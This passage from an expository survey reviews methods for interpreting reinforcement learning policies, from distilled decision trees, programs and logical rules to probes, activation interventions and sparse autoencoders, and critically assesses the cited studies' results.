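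With two hours of computing time, OMDT did at least as well as VIPER in 11 of 13 tasks. In eight tasks, a tree with seven tests came close to the best possible return. In one navigation task, the seven-test tree performed as well as a 68-test tree that copied the optimal policy exactly. A good short policy may therefore exist even when the network's own policy has no short description. However, OMDT needs a complete model of the environment and slows down as the number of states grows. In a version of tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states, VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT scored 0.43.

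### Programs as policies

A tree that tests one feature at a time can need many tests to express a simple rule. The corridor robot turns back when b is below 0.1 + 0.05x, so the threshold differs in each of the ten cells. An exact tree needs nine tests to find the cell and ten to check the charge. A program can state the rule in one line, which would also be correct in a longer corridor, where the tree has no tests for the extra cells.

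Programmatic policies are written in a small language designed for the task, usually with if-then-else statements and arithmetic on named features. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that imitate a trained network. Bastani and colleagues objected that neural networks outperformed those programs even at balancing a pole on a cart.

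Later programs can do that perfectly. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give one that earns the maximum score of 500. It pushes the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31p − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0

and right otherwise, where p and v are the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. This is short enough to check by hand, but it still takes some care to interpret. The angle has the largest coefficient, for instance, but the four quantities are in different units, so this doesn't make it the most important one.

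Searching for programs is slow because a statement is either in the program or not, which leaves nothing to adjust gradually. An earlier method, π-PRL, avoids this problem by assigning a probability to each of many possible programs. It also softens their conditions, so that the policy shifts smoothly from one branch to the other instead of switching at a threshold. The policy is then a weighted average of all the programs, which ordinary gradient-based training can adjust. At the end, π-PRL keeps only the most probable program and makes its conditions sharp again.

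This last step can be costly. The table shows average scores over three training runs.

| Task | π-PRL before choosing one program | After choosing | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (a puzzle with a locked door) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle (a running body) | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze (a four-legged body in a maze) | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

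Hu and colleagues trace the loss to the discarded programs. If these had a total probability of m and an expected return at least κ higher than the remaining program's in every state, discarding them lowers the return by at least mκ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Further training may not recover the loss, because the remaining program can have too few branches to express a good policy.

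To make m small before discarding any programs, DiPRL adds a penalty for the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one program has all the probability. Since m cannot exceed H, pushing H towards zero limits the loss from discarding the other programs. The penalty's strength adjusts automatically during training, because settling on one program too early can mean settling on a bad one. Making the conditions sharp again could still lower the score, since the limit covers only the discarded programs. In the maze, DiPRL's final program also scored well below the average of many programs that π-PRL had before choosing one.

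DiPRL learns a program directly from rewards instead of copying a network, which can be an advantage. On DoorKey, a VIPER tree scored 0.55, although the network it imitated scored 0.97. But VIPER did better than DiPRL on two of the five simpler tasks.

### Size, inputs and readability

The Pong tree with 769 nodes is small for what it does, but few people would want to read it. Testing readability on people is expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measures that a computer could take. They made about 40,000 copies of trained networks in four forms: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. To compare the copies fairly, they "unfolded" each one into plain Python code, with every operation written out in sequence.

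They then measured how long the code took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can be quick to use but long to read, because each decision follows only one path. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

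No form of policy offered the best balance of readability and return in every task. A small neural network did best in a lunar-landing task, and a decision tree did best in Pong. None of the copies solved the Atari game Seaquest, where each state consists of 180 numbers. These rankings broadly agree with earlier studies of human readers, but neither measure accounts for whether the features mean anything to the person reading the code.

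Pruning can make a tree smaller after training. The most successful method in Ringer and Tokic's experiments counts how often the agent uses each node and tries to remove the least-used ones in batches. A rarely used node may still be crucial, so if removing a batch lowers the return too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. In a lunar-landing task with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, one with 117 leaves scored 149, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores varied so much between episodes that the 117-leaf tree's lower score may be partly noise, but most of the original leaves evidently contributed little.

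A tree's inputs can matter as much as its size. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a grid. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw observations matched the networks' choices 78.2% of the time. Adding features such as distances to targets and neighbours raised the match to 89.4%. Adding features of the messages then raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%. Part of the improvement probably came from new information, since the networks also received messages that the raw observations left out.

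Even with these features, each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. Limiting the depth to 10 levels instead of 15 reduced fidelity to 91.2%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the parts of each tree that lead to likely collisions. Each of these parts has 8 to 15 nodes.

A much smaller tree can work well if the policy mostly repeats a few actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections. Their tree had 100 leaves and chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9%, but this was easier to achieve because the network used two of its 219 possible actions far more than the others. One leaf of the tree covered 89.6% of the samples and gave the same action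 for all of them.

The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, while the network did so in 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mainly on which parts of the grid were connected, so an engineer who read the tree to find out why the network had switched a connection would probably get the wrong reason.

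Formulas can be shorter than any useful tree. The five-token formula for a grazing animal in the first section came from a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Wang and colleagues generated 450,100 random formulas, ran them on random inputs, and trained the transformer to work out each formula from 64 examples of its inputs and actions. The training included no data from the animals. On 243 evolved animals, the transformer took 0.63 or 4.08 seconds per formula, depending on how many alternatives it searched. On average, both settings produced more accurate formulas than a genetic search that ran for 45 minutes.

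The transformer needs about 28 hours of training on a powerful graphics processor before it can work this fast, and it can use only the operations in its formula language. As with behaviour cloning, the accuracy scores don't measure how an animal would fare if the formula controlled it and made mistakes that led it into new situations.

### Proving things about the copy

A small tree is also easier to verify than a network. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall and the agent loses if it misses the ball. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that, like the original network, played perfectly in test games. To prove that the tree could never lose, they needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, since the same argument then applies to the next return. They expressed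 the tree and the physics of the game as linear inequalities and used a solver to search for a counterexample.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one test to the top of the tree to choose a safer action in those cases, and the solver then proved that the agent never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

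The original network did not have this flaw, but it may have others that nobody has found. So neither the tree's failure nor the later proof applies to the network. A property proved of a tree applies to the agent if the tree replaces the network, as Milani and colleagues intend their tree to do. If the network stays in control, someone has to show that the tree and the network are close enough for the property to hold for both.

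High fidelity is rarely enough to guarantee that a network is safe when its tree is. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a 0.3% chance that their drones would collide during an episode if the trees controlled them, well within their safety limit of 1%. But the bound from the first section adds up the disagreement over all steps. With 2.1% disagreement and 200 steps, it allows the networks' collision rate to be up to 420 percentage points higher, so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing that the networks stay below 1% would require them to disagree with the trees on no more than about one step in 28,600.

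Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks directly in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. This is reassuringly close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees, but the simulations would be equally strong evidence about the networks without the trees. Even for the trees, the 0.3% is an estimate, because the calculation examines two drones at a time and approximates the behaviour of the others from recorded runs.

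## How can logical rules be learned from what an agent does?

A decision tree takes a fixed list of numbers as input, such as a ball's position and a paddle's speed. Some policies are easier to state in terms of objects and the relations between them. For example, a robot in a building with several chargers might follow the rule "if the battery is low and there is a free charger to the left, go left". A tree that receives the coordinates of every charger needs separate tests for each one, and more tests for each charger added. The rule works unchanged for any number of chargers, because "a free charger" can refer to any of them that is free.

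### Rules about objects

In first-order logic, a predicate can describe a relation between objects, such as "K is to the right of A". A rule has a head, which here is an action, and a body, which is a list of conditions that must all hold. The letters in it are variables, which can stand for any object that meets the conditions. This rule comes from GetOut, a game in which the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy:

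right ← agent(A), key(K), not has_key(A), on_right(K, A)

In plain English, the rule is "go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is to its right". The last condition compares the agent's position with the key's, whatever they are. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time handles such comparisons badly, as it did with the corridor robot's rule. People could give the tree the difference between the two positions as an extra input, but would need to add one for every pair of objects that might matter.

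Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge (facts and rules that people supply at the start). It is difficult in practice mainly because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of actions, objects and relations.

### NUDGE

Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a trained network to narrow the search. Their method, NUDGE, works as follows:

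1. Turn each state into facts about objects. Each fact has a truth value between 0 and 1, such as 0.93 for "the enemy is close to the agent".
2. Start with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". Make longer rules by adding one condition at a time from a list that the researchers allow.
3. Score each new rule by how closely it matches the network's action probabilities when it is the only rule in use. Divide the score by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that vague rules don't win just by applying everywhere. Keep the best few and lengthen them again.
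4. Give the surviving rules random weights and let them play the game. Gradient-based training then adjusts the weights to increase the return.

In any state, a rule's strength is its weight multiplied by the product of its conditions' truth values. The agent is most likely to choose the action with the strongest support.

The network guides the choice of rules, but the last step optimizes only the return and does nothing to keep the agent's choices close to the network's. The result, like a pruned tree, is therefore a new policy rather than a description of the network. Delfosse and colleagues compare the two agents' scores but not how often they choose the same action.

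The guided search finds compact policies. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, NUDGE needed as few as eight rules. A version without guidance had 40 rules and performed worse. NUDGE also coped much better than a neural network when Delfosse and colleagues changed the games after training:

| Changed game | Random play | Neural network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut with five enemies instead of one | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
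| Loot with new chest colours | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 3Fishes with edible fish marked by colour, not size | −0.6 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

In 3Fishes, the researchers replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in the rules. They did not change the rules for the other two games. Readable rules make such edits possible, which is a real advantage, but the 3Fishes score does not show that the agent adapted by itself.

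The evidence from Atari games is weaker. With rules supervised by an expert, NUDGE scored 6,259 on Asterix. Delfosse and colleagues compare this with 124.5 for DQN, a standard neural agent. They took the DQN score from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), which reports results from two tests. The 124.5 comes from the harder test, which starts from positions human players had reached, and it is lower than the 164.5 scored by random play. With ordinary starts, DQN scored 6,012 and an improved version scored 15,150.

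NUDGE's rules are also harder to interpret than their plain wording suggests. When Delfosse and colleagues set all the weights to 1, the score in Loot fell from 5.7 to 0.5, about the same as random play, so readers can learn little about how the agent behaves from the rules without their weights. The labels the researchers added to clarify the rules' purpose can also mislead. In the published rules for 3Fishes, "down to dodge" and "up to eat" apply under identical conditions, when a bigger fish is to the agent's left.

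### Finding rules for an existing agent

Veronese and colleagues, by contrast, leave the agent unchanged and look for rules that reproduce its recorded actions. Their main test was a simulated warehouse in which two robots earn a reward for each requested shelf they deliver. The warehouse is an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are requested at any time. Each robot sees up to three cells in every direction and has four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, and load or unload a shelf.

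The researchers wrote a function that turns what a robot sees into four predicates. One records whether the robot is carrying a requested shelf, another shelf or nothing. The other three give the direction and distance of requested shelves, delivery points and the other robot.

Each recorded step then becomes an example. Suppose a robot carrying nothing sees a requested shelf one cell to the north and moves forward. The example consists of the two facts about the robot's load and the shelf's position, the action the rules must produce (forward), and the actions they must not produce (left, right and load).

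The program ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. A perfect fit is often impossible, because a robot may act differently in two situations that have the same facts. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) describes how ILASP can handle such noise by minimising the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to fit. A rule that explains only a few steps may then add more length than it removes in penalties. A trade-off like this presumably explains why the warehouse rules leave most steps unexplained.

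For one robot, the best run ended with ten rules, including this one, in slightly simplified notation:

load ← ego(nothing), good_shelf(east, 0), good_shelf(south, 0)

Under this rule, the robot loads if it is carrying nothing, a requested shelf is at distance 0 to the east, and a requested shelf is at distance 0 to the south. If both conditions refer to the same shelf, the shelf is in the robot's own cell, which makes sense because these robots lift shelves from underneath. But Veronese and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that the robot is one cell directly below the shelf, which should be distance 1 to the north. The predicates don't identify individual shelves, so the two conditions could also refer to different ones. This suggests that a short rule in familiar words can be hard to interpret, even for the people who chose the words.

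### Four measures

Veronese and colleagues define four measures for rule sets of this kind.

An action's activation rate is how often the rules produce that action when the agent takes it. If a robot loads a shelf ten times and the rules produce "load" nine of those times, the rate is 90%.

Feature coverage is the share of the conditions in a rule set that use a given predicate. The robot's two loading rules above contain six conditions, not counting distance limits. Two of the six concern requested shelves, so the coverage of that predicate is a third.

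Syntactic distance measures how much the wording of two rule sets differs. If B₁ and B₂ are the sets of rule bodies that they contain for some action, the distance is

1 − |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|.

The fraction, known as the Jaccard overlap, is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Averaging over the actions gives a distance for the whole rule set.

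Semantic distance applies the same formula to the sets of actions that two rule sets produce in the same situation. If one produces "forward" and "left" and the other only "forward", the overlap and the distance are both 1/2. The distance is then averaged over many situations. Two rule sets with entirely different wording can have a semantic distance of zero.

### Cooperating robots and an adversary

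As the warehouse robots trained, the activation rate of their rule sets rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The rate rose considerably for loading but stayed almost flat for moving and turning. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because they can replace one another. For example, three left turns have the same effect as one right turn, but nothing can replace loading.

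During training, the semantic distance between the two robots' rules fell for every action except turning right, meaning that the rules came to recommend more similar actions. The syntactic distance, which compares the rules' wording, hardly fell. This is unsurprising, because the formula for syntactic distance counts two rule bodies as the same only if they match exactly. By this measure, "a shelf at most one cell north" and "a shelf at most two cells north" are as different as two rules with nothing in common.

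The other multi-agent test was a game in which one of two landmarks is the goal. Two defenders know which one it is and try to stay near it while keeping away an adversary, who has to guess. The semantic distance between defenders and adversary was high, as expected for agents with opposing aims, but it was nearly as high between the two defenders, who had the same aim. Veronese and colleagues think each defender may have learned to cover a different landmark. This is plausible, and one could check it by looking at where the defenders went.

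In both tests, the distances kept changing after the agents' returns had levelled off. The policies may therefore have kept changing in ways that did not show up in the returns, although the extracted rules can also vary between sets of recordings.

### What the measures leave out

The activation rate doesn't penalise rules for producing actions the agent did not take. Suppose a robot loads ten times in 100 steps, and the rules produce "load" in 40 steps, including nine of those ten. The activation rate is 90%, but the rules are wrong in 31 of those 40 steps. A rule set that always produced all four actions would score 100% for every action without showing when the robot takes each one.

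ILASP discourages such rules because each example lists the actions that the rules must not produce, but this applies only to the recordings it learns from. Veronese and colleagues also tried the warehouse rules on recordings from larger and harder warehouses. The activation rate for loading stayed fairly high, and they concluded that the loading rules are good candidates for reuse. But the rate would also stay high if the rules produced "load" too freely in the new settings. Reporting how often the robot actually loaded when the rules produced "load" would show whether this happened.

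The figure for a whole rule set is also hard to interpret. Veronese and colleagues describe it as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, so with four actions it could reach 400%. If "almost 30%" is that sum, the rules capture each action only about 7% of the time on average. If it is the share of all steps, the rules still miss more than two-thirds of the robots' decisions.

This incompleteness weakens the comparisons between agents. Two rule sets that each explain 30% of a robot's steps could match perfectly while the robots behave differently in the other 70%. In many situations neither rule set may produce any action, which makes the overlap 0/0, and counting that as a match would imply that the robots agree when the rules give no evidence of it. The fall in semantic distance may also partly reflect better rules, because early in training the rules explained only 8% of the behaviour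 and could have differed even if the robots did not. Giving both networks the same observations and comparing their actions is a more direct way to test whether two policies have become more alike. The rules could then help to describe where the policies differ.

Feature coverage counts how often a predicate appears, so a condition in a rule that never applies counts as much as one in a rule that applies constantly. Veronese and colleagues therefore also tested the rules by scrambling one predicate at a time, for example by changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying some other shelf". The activation rate fell most when they scrambled the robot's status or the requested shelves, so these are the predicates the rules rely on most. The test leaves the network's recorded actions unchanged, so it can't show what the network itself would do if the robot's status or the requested shelves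 changed.

Incomplete rules can still be useful for training. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) learned rules from an agent in a small grid with one key and a locked door, then used them to guide new agents in larger grids with up to four keys. In one version, they multiplied the probability of each action the rules recommend by up to 2, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. This boost shrinks to zero as training continues, which limits the harm a bad rule can do. This version was the only method they tested that came close to the best possible return in the largest grid with four keys. The rules only need to lead the agent to good actions early on, so they can help even if they don't describe the final agent.

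### The limits of the vocabulary

Rules can contain only the terms that someone has put into their vocabulary. If two situations have the same description in those terms, any rule set produces the same actions in both. If the agent acts differently in them, the rules must be wrong about at least one of the two, however long the search for rules runs.

Veronese and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car at a road intersection seems to be a case of this. The car can slow down, speed up or keep its speed. The rules captured the first two actions well but keeping speed poorly, and the researchers explain that keeping a low speed is quite different from keeping a high one. The car's network receives its speed as an input, but none of the predicates describes speed, so the rules cannot distinguish these two cases.

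The warehouse vocabulary may have a similar gap, because no predicate records which way a robot is facing. Moving forward takes the robot north only if it is facing north. Unless "north" means "straight ahead", a rule such as "go forward if there is a shelf to the north" is missing a necessary condition about the robot's direction.

A simple way to detect gaps in the vocabulary is to group the recorded steps by their facts and count how often the agent takes the most common action in each group. The total across groups is the largest number of recorded steps that any rules with one action per situation could match. If it is low, the agent is choosing partly at random or the vocabulary lacks something that affects its choices. If it is high but the rules still fit badly, the problem is in the search or the preference for short rules.

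NUDGE has the same limitation. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that it can approximate a network only if its language is expressive enough, and they suggest that future systems might invent their own predicates.

Even a complete list of predicates doesn't specify what each one means. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that "left of" needs a different definition in each of three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, being left of a diver doesn't depend on height. In Skiing, the player has to be left of the midpoint between two flags. In earlier systems, including NUDGE, people wrote these definitions by hand.

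GRAIL instead learns each predicate as a small neural network that takes the offset between two objects and returns a truth value. Training rewards a high score in the game and penalises departures from a generic definition written by a language model. The table shows scores in a simplified version of Kangaroo without enemies. Where there are two figures, each comes from a different language model.

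| Source of the definitions | Score |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 |
| GRAIL | 3,540 and 3,625 |
| Learned from the game alone | 1,280 |
| Written by a language model and not adapted | 1,112 and 910 |

The learned definitions did not always match the words. In some cases "left of the ladder" was true beside a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward. Such errors typically appeared when the penalty was weak. But Shindo and colleagues found that performance improved as the definitions moved away from the language model's generic ones, so a strong penalty can limit performance. A person who reads "go right if left of the ladder" would have to inspect the small network that defines the phrase to know when the rule applies.

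## Are the categories present inside the network itself?

A tree or a set of rules can match a policy's choices while using categories that appear nowhere in the network. Researchers check whether the network itself has a category such as "low battery" by examining its activations, the numbers its layers compute to turn an observation into an action.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict whether a concept applies from the activations of one layer. To probe the corridor robot for "the charge is below 0.3", one would run the robot, save a layer's activations z at each step, and record whether the statement was true. The probe computes w·z + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the policy. If the probe predicts accurately on new steps, the layer contains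 the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could work out many concepts from the raw observation alone. A network's layers can only make information already in the input easier to extract. A probe's score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the scores of similar probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.

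### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to explore lines of play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for concepts that chess players use. Some of these, such as king safety and mobility, came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

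Many of the probes did badly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point in training, their scores rose quickly across roughly the first ten layers of the network and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues report in the study's preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), that from 64,000 steps onwards, probes could account for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

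They also fitted a formula that uses a handful of chess concepts to predict the network's estimate of who will win. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space had a measurable influence after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility appeared only after 8,000 steps and did not matter much until 32,000. The relative values of the pieces ended up close to those in chess textbooks.

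This formula is another surrogate, so it shows only that the concepts and the estimates are correlated. But Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, described a similar order after studying games between saved versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He noticed that king safety improved in later versions.

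Some probes failed throughout the network, especially those for concepts about pawns. The network may still represent these concepts, because the training method pushed each probe to use few activations, and information about pawns may be spread across the board. Other concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in the early layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different chess network, whose early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and whose deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". A more mundane possibility is that the deeper layers are choosing a move, which no longer requires those concepts.

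### Why a successful probe is not enough

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. If the corridor robot's network also received the temperature, its first layer might pass this number along, so that a probe could read it perfectly, even if the later layers didn't use it. AlphaZero may contain a real example. Probes could read "imbalance", Stockfish's assessment of each side's mix of pieces, from the early layers but not from the last one, and imbalance had almost no weight in the formula for the network's estimates. The network therefore doesn't seem to use imbalance directly to estimate who is winning.

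A probe can also succeed because the network tracks something else that correlates with the concept. The robot's battery drains as it works, so a probe for "hours since the last charge" could score well even if the network tracks the battery level and not time. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from such a confounder. Testing the probe on new positions does not help if the two are correlated there too.

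To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers can change the concept and see whether the network's behaviour changes. This is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change others. If a queen is shielding its own king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can alter the activations instead of the board, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, which may make its later computations incoherent.

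### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes successful interventions in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no built-in model for predicting the results of its actions, but it behaves as if it plans. For instance, it solves more puzzles if it has to wait a few steps before moving. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it really forms a plan during that time.

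Each of the agent's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues probed each square for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode ended.

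Each probe had only 160 weights (32 for each of the five answers), yet these probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its information about a square at that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. A route may change if it is found to be blocked or if two boxes are routed to the same target. Selected examples can be misleading, but Bush and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy over 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to wait for five steps. The probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the wait went on, as one would expect if the agent was refining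 a plan.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. A probe's 32 weights for a given answer, such as "never", form a vector w. Adding w to the 32 numbers for a square, g, pushes the square towards that answer:

g → g + w

Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of a similar size.

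| What the researchers tried to redirect | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors outperformed the random ones by 60 to 71 percentage points for the agent's path and by 25 to 77 points for the box's. Requiring the agent to solve the level also matters, because a merely confused agent would probably not finish it.

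However, random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates for the agent's path varied widely between the five sets that Bush and colleagues tried. Perhaps almost any disturbance can make the agent leave the short route. The result for boxes in layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there. The levels are also less varied than their number suggests, since the 200 of each type are rotations and reflections of 25 handmade ones.

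Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A memory with the same layout as the board makes a plan unusually easy to find and edit, and most networks offer nothing so convenient. (Causal abstraction, a formal version of this kind of test, compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler model of it.)

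### Concepts that people lack

A probe can only look for a concept that someone has already chosen, so it cannot find concepts that nobody has thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They represent a concept as a vector v that helps to explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. AlphaZero's search provides both a preferred line and worse alternatives. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one, v must satisfy

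v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

for every t, so the preferred line never has less of the concept than the other. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, the method favours those with few non-zero entries.

Many of the resulting vectors are useless or represent something people already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether each vector could be taught. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line fitted the vector, trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then kept only vectors that they could reconstruct more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original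 vectors.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
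| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero's solution was to attack from g5 first, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreat to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's position so much that a later queen sacrifice works for White. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

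The trial, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, is weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They may just have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions could have helped test this, but Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with their artificial students. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with only four per concept, that variation could have affected the results.

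The statistics may also be less precise than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if eight scores rose, three stayed the same and two fell, the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be above zero, but much less certainly.

Kambhampati and colleagues predicted that machines might have to teach people missing concepts, and this trial is an early attempt. But the grandmasters learned from examples and did not receive a symbol they could use in a rule. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop puzzle's concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, but warn that such descriptions may be incomplete.

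### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for many concepts at once, without needing them named in advance. It is useful because a network can track more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains this for robot policies.

Suppose a layer of the corridor robot's network has only two numbers, and represents "low battery" as (1, 0), "at the charger" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "path blocked" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is negative for both "at the charger" and "path blocked", which are unrelated, so it has no clear meaning by itself. But if only one of the three is active at a time, the pair (−1, 1.74) must mean "at the charger" with a strength of 2.

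A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of such directions, called features. It is trained to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features from which it can accurately rebuild the original numbers. To keep most features at zero, it either penalizes feature activity during training or keeps only the K strongest features. Unlike the autoencoders in quantized bottleneck insertion, it usually turns the activations into a longer list of numbers rather than a shorter one.

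Several papers from 2026 apply this method to robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* uses 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at a time, to look for patterns that accompany success and failure in 500 recorded attempts. *Beyond Task Success* adds a training term that makes little-used features reconstruct what the others miss.

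*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the player must work out an unstated rule for putting shapes into buckets. The sparse autoencoder's features must also predict the agent's preferences among actions, which encourages the autoencoder to keep information relevant to behaviour. The researchers then compare the features with human concepts, such as which shape and bucket the agent selected.

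The features have no names, so someone has to examine the situations that activate each one and decide what those situations have in common. For language models, researchers are also trying to translate the activity directly into text. With thousands of features, some will seem meaningful by chance. If none of 2,048 features were related to failure, about 100 would still appear to be related to it in a test at the standard 5% significance level.

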